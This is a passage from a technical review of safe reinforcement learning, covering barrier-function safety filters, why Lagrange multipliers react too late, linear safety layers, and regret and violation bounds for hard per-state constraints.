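as long as the motion stays in a bounded region and αΔt is at most 1. Here μ is the largest error in h that a single step can cause. With α = 1, a step of 0.01 seconds and an error of 0.0001 per step, the total error is at most 0.01. It shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

In the main comparison, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random test environments.

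| Training | Reached the goal, filter on | Reached the goal, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one, as we would expect if the filter hid the consequences of bad proposals. The penalty accounts for most of what the policy learned. The gap between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is small enough to be chance, although it widened to 91.7 against 87.6 percent with random disturbances to the robot's motion. Training with the filter also prevented violations during learning, which the penalty alone did not.

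Even the best policy failed in 7.3 percent of environments without the filter, compared with 1.0 percent with it. This difference is a reason to keep the filter where the hardware allows, although Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to deploy policies without one. They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed 30 cm steps without a filter. A policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on those steps. These were demonstrations and don't establish a failure rate.

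Ma and colleagues' SSAC experiments also included a run-time filter. The filtered agent earned about as much reward as SSAC but learned more slowly. The filtered agent used PPO, while SSAC builds on soft actor-critic, so the difference in speed may have nothing to do with the filter.

### Models, conservative sets and learned errors

Barrier methods need a model of the system, but they can tolerate some error in it. Suppose an unmodelled disturbance makes h fall up to w per second faster than the condition allows. At h = −w/α, the condition requires h to rise at a rate of w, which cancels the disturbance, so h can't fall any further. With w = 0.5 and α = 1, the lowest value h can reach is −0.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which an enlarged set like this one, h ≥ −w/α, remains invariant. A designer can compensate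 by setting a stricter limit, at least w/α inside the true boundary, provided that the actuators can enforce it.

A simplified model may also be enough. Yang and colleagues' humanoid has many joints, but their obstacle filter models only its horizontal velocity. The guarantee then applies to the simplified model and doesn't cover the real robot's legs or balance.

Barrier methods can also be too cautious. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) explains that the designer has to choose, from the currently safe states, a subset in which the system can remain. Any subset smaller than the largest feasible region rules out some safe behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues note that this also limits what the agent can explore. The braking car avoids this problem because its barrier function describes the largest feasible region exactly. For complicated surroundings, *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*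 (2025) constructs safety functions by solving Poisson's equation, so nobody has to design a formula for each obstacle.

Valid conditions can conflict even when each can be satisfied alone. Suppose the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the wall ahead, but at no more than 3 m/s² to avoid being hit by a lorry close behind. A penalised shortfall, as in RL-CBF, lets the filter return an action, but that action breaks one of the limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies in advance that a filter will always have a solution within a given region, and identifies conflicts that no choice of decay rate can resolve. The certificates apply to linear systems with linear safety limits.

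The filter is also slower with more than one condition, because the simple formula no longer applies and a numerical solver has to run at every step. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) replaces the solver with an explicit calculation, which makes it practical to train with several barrier conditions.

Learned barriers and models add errors. A filter changes the agent's actions, which sends the system to states that may be missing from the training data. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) addresses this by adapting conservative Q-learning, an offline method that gives low values to unfamiliar actions.

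A filter that allows for model error can still fail if the model is too inaccurate. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter based on a learned linear model, with a margin for the model's error. On two quadrotor tasks, the lowest h in each episode averaged between 0.24 and 0.36, above zero. On two tasks with speed limits, it averaged about −7.8 for a walking robot and −18.8 for HalfCheetah, and it didn't improve during training. The error margin on those two tasks was so large that the filter was effectively inactive.

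## Can a per-state limit hold while the agent is still learning?

A filter with a valid barrier function and a reasonable model can keep an agent safe from its first step. Multiplier methods start without either, and their theorems concern the policy at the end of training, which can be safe even if many earlier policies were not. For example, an agent that crashes in 200 of its first 1,000 episodes and never again may still end up with a policy that satisfies the strictest limit in every state. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine.

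*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised form of its update converges to zero cost and to the highest reward that a zero-cost policy can earn. The result does not rule out violations at any stage before convergence.

### Why a multiplier reacts too late

Dual ascent raises a multiplier in proportion to the excess cost, so the agent has to exceed the limit before the multiplier can rise. Suppose the limit in some state is zero, and a risky action earns 4 more units of reward than a safe one but has a cost of 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero, the agent prefers the risky action until the multiplier reaches 4, which takes 40 updates. If each update follows one visit to the state, the agent violates the limit 40 times.

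Starting with a high multiplier doesn't solve this. The multiplier scales the critic's estimate of cost, and if the agent has never incurred a cost, that estimate may be close to zero. Even a multiplier of 1,000 then adds almost no penalty. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) makes the same point about penalties in the reward, which require the agent to break the constraints often enough for the penalty to spread through its value estimates.

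A predicted violation can also raise the multiplier, as in SSAC, but SSAC's prediction relied on an energy function that a designer supplied.

### Two actions and no information

No algorithm can guarantee zero violations during learning if it starts with no information about which actions are unsafe. Suppose a robot has to turn left or right, and one of the two paths leads into a pit. The robot doesn't know which, and it turns left with probability q. It falls in with probability q if the pit is on the left and 1 − q if the pit is on the right. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. This holds for every algorithm, because the robot has no data before its first choice.

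If there are 100 such forks and a separate coin toss determines where each pit is, the robot falls in 50 times on average, because what it learns at one fork doesn't help at the next.

If the robot also has a third action, staying put, and is told that this action is safe, it can avoid the pits forever by staying put, but it never learns which path is clear. To make progress safely, it also needs a way to draw conclusions about actions it hasn't tried. The table lists what can replace experience.

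| Prior knowledge | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A safe action in each state | Something to do when in doubt | Reveals little about other actions |
| A safe starting policy | Data without violations | Covers only the states it visits |
| A smooth cost | Limits on the cost of similar actions | Fails where the cost jumps |
| A model | Predictions of what an action will do | Errors in the model |
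| A simulator | A place to make mistakes | Differences from the real system |

If the cost changes smoothly with the action, an agent that knows one safe action can find others without exceeding the limit. Suppose the cost changes by at most 2 per unit of action, the limit is 1, and action 0 has a cost of 0.2. Then every action up to 0.4 must be safe. If the agent tries 0.4 and observes a cost of 0.5, it can go on to 0.65. It can keep expanding the known safe range this way, but if actions between 1 and 2 are unsafe, it never reaches the safe ones beyond 2.

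A safe starting policy can also serve as a fallback. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a cautious policy takes over when the learned model becomes too uncertain. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows that an agent may rarely need such a policy. Its algorithm has no violations, and the number of times it uses the safe policy grows only logarithmically. However, its safety limit applies to a whole episode rather than to each state.

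### The linear safety layer

Dalal and colleagues wanted a system such as a data-centre cooling plant to stay within its limits throughout learning, using only records of past operation. They train a small network g(s) to predict how an action a will change a safety reading $\bar c$, such as a temperature:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s) \cdot a$$

The prediction is linear in the action, though the slope g(s) can vary with the state in any way. If the limit is C and the policy proposes an action a₀, the safety layer corrects it with the barrier filter's formula, using the learned slope in place of a known model:

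$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)\cdot a_0 - C}{\lVert g(s) \rVert^2}\Big), \qquad a = a_0 - \lambda\, g(s)$$

If a room is at 26°C with a limit of 27°C, and each unit of action adds 2°C, a proposed action of 1 gives a predicted temperature of 28°C. The multiplier is then (28 − 27)/4 = 0.25, and the corrected action is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which lowers the predicted temperature to 27°C.

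Dalal and colleagues prove that the formula gives the smallest correction if some action satisfies the predicted limits and at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. The proof concerns the learned linear model, so the real system is safe only if the predictions are also accurate, the actuators can carry out the correction, and one step is enough to avert the danger.

That last requirement fails for anything with inertia unless corrections start early. In the spaceship tasks, where the agent controls thrust, the layer began correcting actions when the ship was 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. That distance is enough only if the ship is moving slowly enough to stop within it.

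They tested the layer on two tasks with a ball and two with the spaceship, training ten agents on each. No agent with the layer violated a constraint. Agents that were instead penalized for getting close to the walls violated constraints in a significant share of episodes, at all six widths of the penalty zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

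The published counts come from evaluation episodes run after each training episode, not from the training episodes. The network also had to learn from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and each episode ended if the agent broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues expect that in a real plant a backup controller would take over at a conservative threshold, so that these early mistakes do no damage.

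### Measuring the reward lost while learning

Theoretical work on this problem usually measures regret, the reward that the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy π*:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode k. If regret grows as √K, then 100 times as many episodes bring ten times the total loss, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. Regret doesn't measure safety. An unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, which makes its regret negative, so a theorem also has to limit violations.

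### Staying inside a known safe region

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies problems in which the next state is random and some states are unsafe no matter what the agent does in them.

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It accepts an action only if the highest plausible cost is within the limit for every possible next state, and if all those next states have an acceptable action of their own. Suppose a bridge leads to a good road 99 times in 100, and otherwise to a dead end where every action breaks the limit. The algorithm rejects the bridge, and would reject it even if the chance of reaching the dead end were one in a million.

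With probability 1 − p, the agent then satisfies the limit at every step of every episode. If p = 0.05, the chance of even one violation during learning is at most 5 percent.

The guarantee requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent has to start with a safe policy and know its costs, because otherwise it could not avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode. It must also know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. If it didn't know about the dead end, it might cross the bridge, and it might never use the good road if it wrongly expected a dead end there.

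The transition probabilities and costs must be linear in d known features. The regret bound also requires that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences, and that the available actions form a connected range around the known safe one (star convexity). For episodes of H steps, regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d H^3 \sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta_c$ is the limit, minus the highest cost of the known safe policy, minus an allowance for how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. If these are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, the margin is 0.2. Halving it to 0.1 doubles the bound. Shi and colleagues prove that every safe algorithm has a regret of at least order $\max\{dH\sqrt{K},\, H/\Delta_c^2\}$ in the worst case, so some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. "Near-optimal" in the title refers mainly to the number of episodes, since a gap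 of order H²√d remains between the bounds.

Star convexity is a strong assumption for driving. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can merge either by waiting for another vehicle or by accelerating ahead of it. Both are safe, but nothing in between is available. The paper's algorithm first samples actions very close to a known safe one. Because the cost is linear in the features, these samples are enough to estimate the cost of the distant option without trying it.

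They assume that every state has a zero-cost action, and they consider only unsafe actions, not unsafe states. Violations are again zero with high probability, and regret grows as √K.

Roknilamouki and colleagues also found an error in an influential 2021 proof by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, which had treated the set of permitted actions as fixed. A tiny change in an estimated cost can remove the best action from that set. With a limit of 1, for instance, the action is permitted at an estimated cost of 0.999 but not at 1.001, so the estimated value of the state can drop suddenly. They repaired the proof for star-convex problems.

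### Exploring aggressively instead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) study an agent that has no known safe action. They assume only that every state has some safe action, which the agent has to find. They accept that violations will happen and try to keep their total small.

Like RePO, they add up violations without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones.

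Wei and colleagues' algorithm judges untested actions by the lowest cost within the range of uncertainty. Suppose an action's estimated cost is −0.1 ± 0.3. Shi and colleagues' approach would use the upper end, 0.2, and forbid the action. Wei and colleagues use the lower end, −0.4, and allow it. The agent therefore tries doubtful actions early and quickly learns which ones to avoid.

In episode k, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

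$$Q(s,a) - Z_k \max\{\hat g(s,a),\, 0\}$$

where $\hat g$ is the optimistic estimate of cost. There is a separate penalty Z for each step number within an episode, though not for each state. It rises by the amount of each observed violation and never falls below k. If episodes last 15 steps and the reward per step is at most 1, two actions can differ in estimated return by at most 15. By episode 1,000, the agent will therefore reject any action with an optimistic cost above 0.015 if another has none. The minimum rises whether or not violations occur, so the method resembles a fixed schedule of increasing penalties more than dual ascent.

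For linear costs, the total violation is at most of order $H\sqrt{dK}$, and regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. Wei and colleagues also prove that any algorithm has an expected total violation of order $\sqrt{HK}$ on some problems. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing.

On a 10 × 10 grid with hazards, the algorithm earned about as much reward as an unconstrained agent, with a far lower safety cost. An agent with an ordinary multiplier learned little. Safe actions had a cost of −1 in this test, so each one lowered the ordinary multiplier and helped to offset later violations. The test covers only one small environment, but the ordinary multiplier has the same weakness here as in the two-prompt example for language models.

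### Limiting exposure to damage

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, ask how many times an agent has to take unsafe actions before it has identified them all. They call this number the agent's exposure, and count an unsafe action even if it causes no damage.

In the simplest case there is only one state, and an action is safe only if it never causes damage. The agent tries actions at random and permanently drops any that causes damage. An action that causes damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ tries on average. With three unsafe actions that cause damage 50, 10 and 1 percent of the time, the expected number of unsafe tries is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112, but the agent suffers damage at most three times. That is reasonable in exchange for permanent safety if the damage is a scratch, but may not be if it is a crash.

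Tolerating a small rate of damage makes the task harder, because one accident no longer proves that an action is unsafe. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and the agent accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly dropping an action that causes damage at most 5 percent of the time. The bound is then about 146 tries for each unsafe action. If the agent only has to avoid wrongly dropping actions that cause damage at most 1 percent of the time, the bound falls to about 22, but the agent may drop more actions that are within the limit.

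In a problem with several states, damage can occur some steps after the action that made it possible. Castellano and colleagues mark a pair of state and action as unsafe if it causes damage, or if it leads to a state where every action is already marked. The expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe pairs is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1)$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L is the longest delay before damage can appear. With 100 states, 4 actions, a ρ of 0.1 and a delay of 4 steps, the bound is about 120,000. Castellano and colleagues concede that it is loose.

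This exposure is finite, unlike a total that grows as √K. But the proof assumes the agent can try any action in any state on demand, which usually requires a simulator or a system that is easy to reset. The agent also can't tell when it has finished unless it knows something about ρ, because an action that causes damage once in a million tries looks safe for a very long time.

In a robot navigation test, an agent with a learned table of unsafe actions reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. Ordinary Q-learning reached it in 49 after 50,000 episodes. However, learning the table had taken two million episodes, which ended early if the robot hit something.

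### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) weakens the assumptions further. It requires only that some unknown policy is safe from the start state, so other states may have no safe action. In problems with finitely many states, total violation still grows at most as √K, where K is the number of episodes. If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by some fixed amount, it grows only as a power of log K. Going from 1,000 to a million episodes multiplies √K by about 32 but only doubles log K. Wei and colleagues' lower bound doesn't contradict this, because the hard problem used to prove it can depend on K.

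The limit here applies to the mean cost of each action in each state. An action with a mean cost of 0.4 satisfies a limit of 0.5 even if its cost is 1 on two tries in five.

| Work | What the agent knows in advance | Total violation over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A safe policy, its costs and all possible next states | None, with high probability |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | A zero-cost action in every state | None, with high probability |
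| Wei and colleagues | That every state has a safe action | At most of order √K |
| Zuo and colleagues | That some policy is safe from the start | At most of order √K, and far less with a fixed cost gap |
| Castellano and colleagues | Nothing, but it can sample any state and action | Finite expected exposure |

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines violations to an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation doesn't grow with the number of episodes. However, it measures violation for each policy rather than for each state.

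For continuous states, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) shows how to keep a one-dimensional linear system within a safe region with high probability while learning its dynamics, with regret that grows as the square root of the number of steps. Schiffer and Janson also prove that the agent learns faster than in the unconstrained problem when the constraint affects the best controller. Zuo and colleagues likewise find that a safety limit can make rewards easier to learn by ruling out actions with unpredictable results.

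### Updating an agent after deployment

An agent that keeps learning after deployment keeps changing its policy, and therefore the states it visits. The theorems on hard constraints account for this because their confidence bounds hold for data produced by the agent's own choices. A multiplier network has no such guarantee when its training data shifts.

All the results in the table assume fixed costs and transition probabilities, so they don't cover an environment that changes. Suppose an agent has observed an average cost of 0.2 for an action 1,000 times, with a limit of 1. Then a part wears out and the cost rises to 1.2. The overall average won't exceed the limit until the agent has taken the action another 4,000 times. If the agent averages only the latest 100 observations, this takes about 80 times, but the smaller sample makes its estimates less certain. A known safe action may also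 stop being safe. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violation when constraints change slowly, but its setting is online learning, where a decision doesn't affect the next state.

Data from older policies harm some methods less than others. Dalal and colleagues' network predicts a single step, and Castellano and colleagues' table records whether damage can follow even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Neither depends on which policy collected the data, provided that the data cover the relevant actions. A cost value function depends on the agent's policy, so the critic has to relearn it after each update, and in the meantime the multipliers respond to out-of-date estimates.

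Most of the proofs do not apply to neural networks. The linear theorems require costs and transitions to be exactly linear in known features, and Roknilamouki and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning, with its irregular feature spaces, to future research. Castellano and colleagues rely on a table, where marking one action as unsafe leaves every other entry unchanged, whereas updating a network can change its other estimates too. Low prediction error also does not guarantee safety. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each training episode, their network predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well.

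A fixed backup controller can keep its guarantee through all the agent's updates if neither the controller nor the rule for switching to it depends on anything the agent learns. Both must still suit current conditions, so worn brakes would require an earlier switch.

An operator can also keep the old policy running while a copy trains on recorded data, and switch to the copy only after testing it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a violation takes about 3,000 test runs without any violations. Each further update produces a different policy, which needs its own set of test runs.
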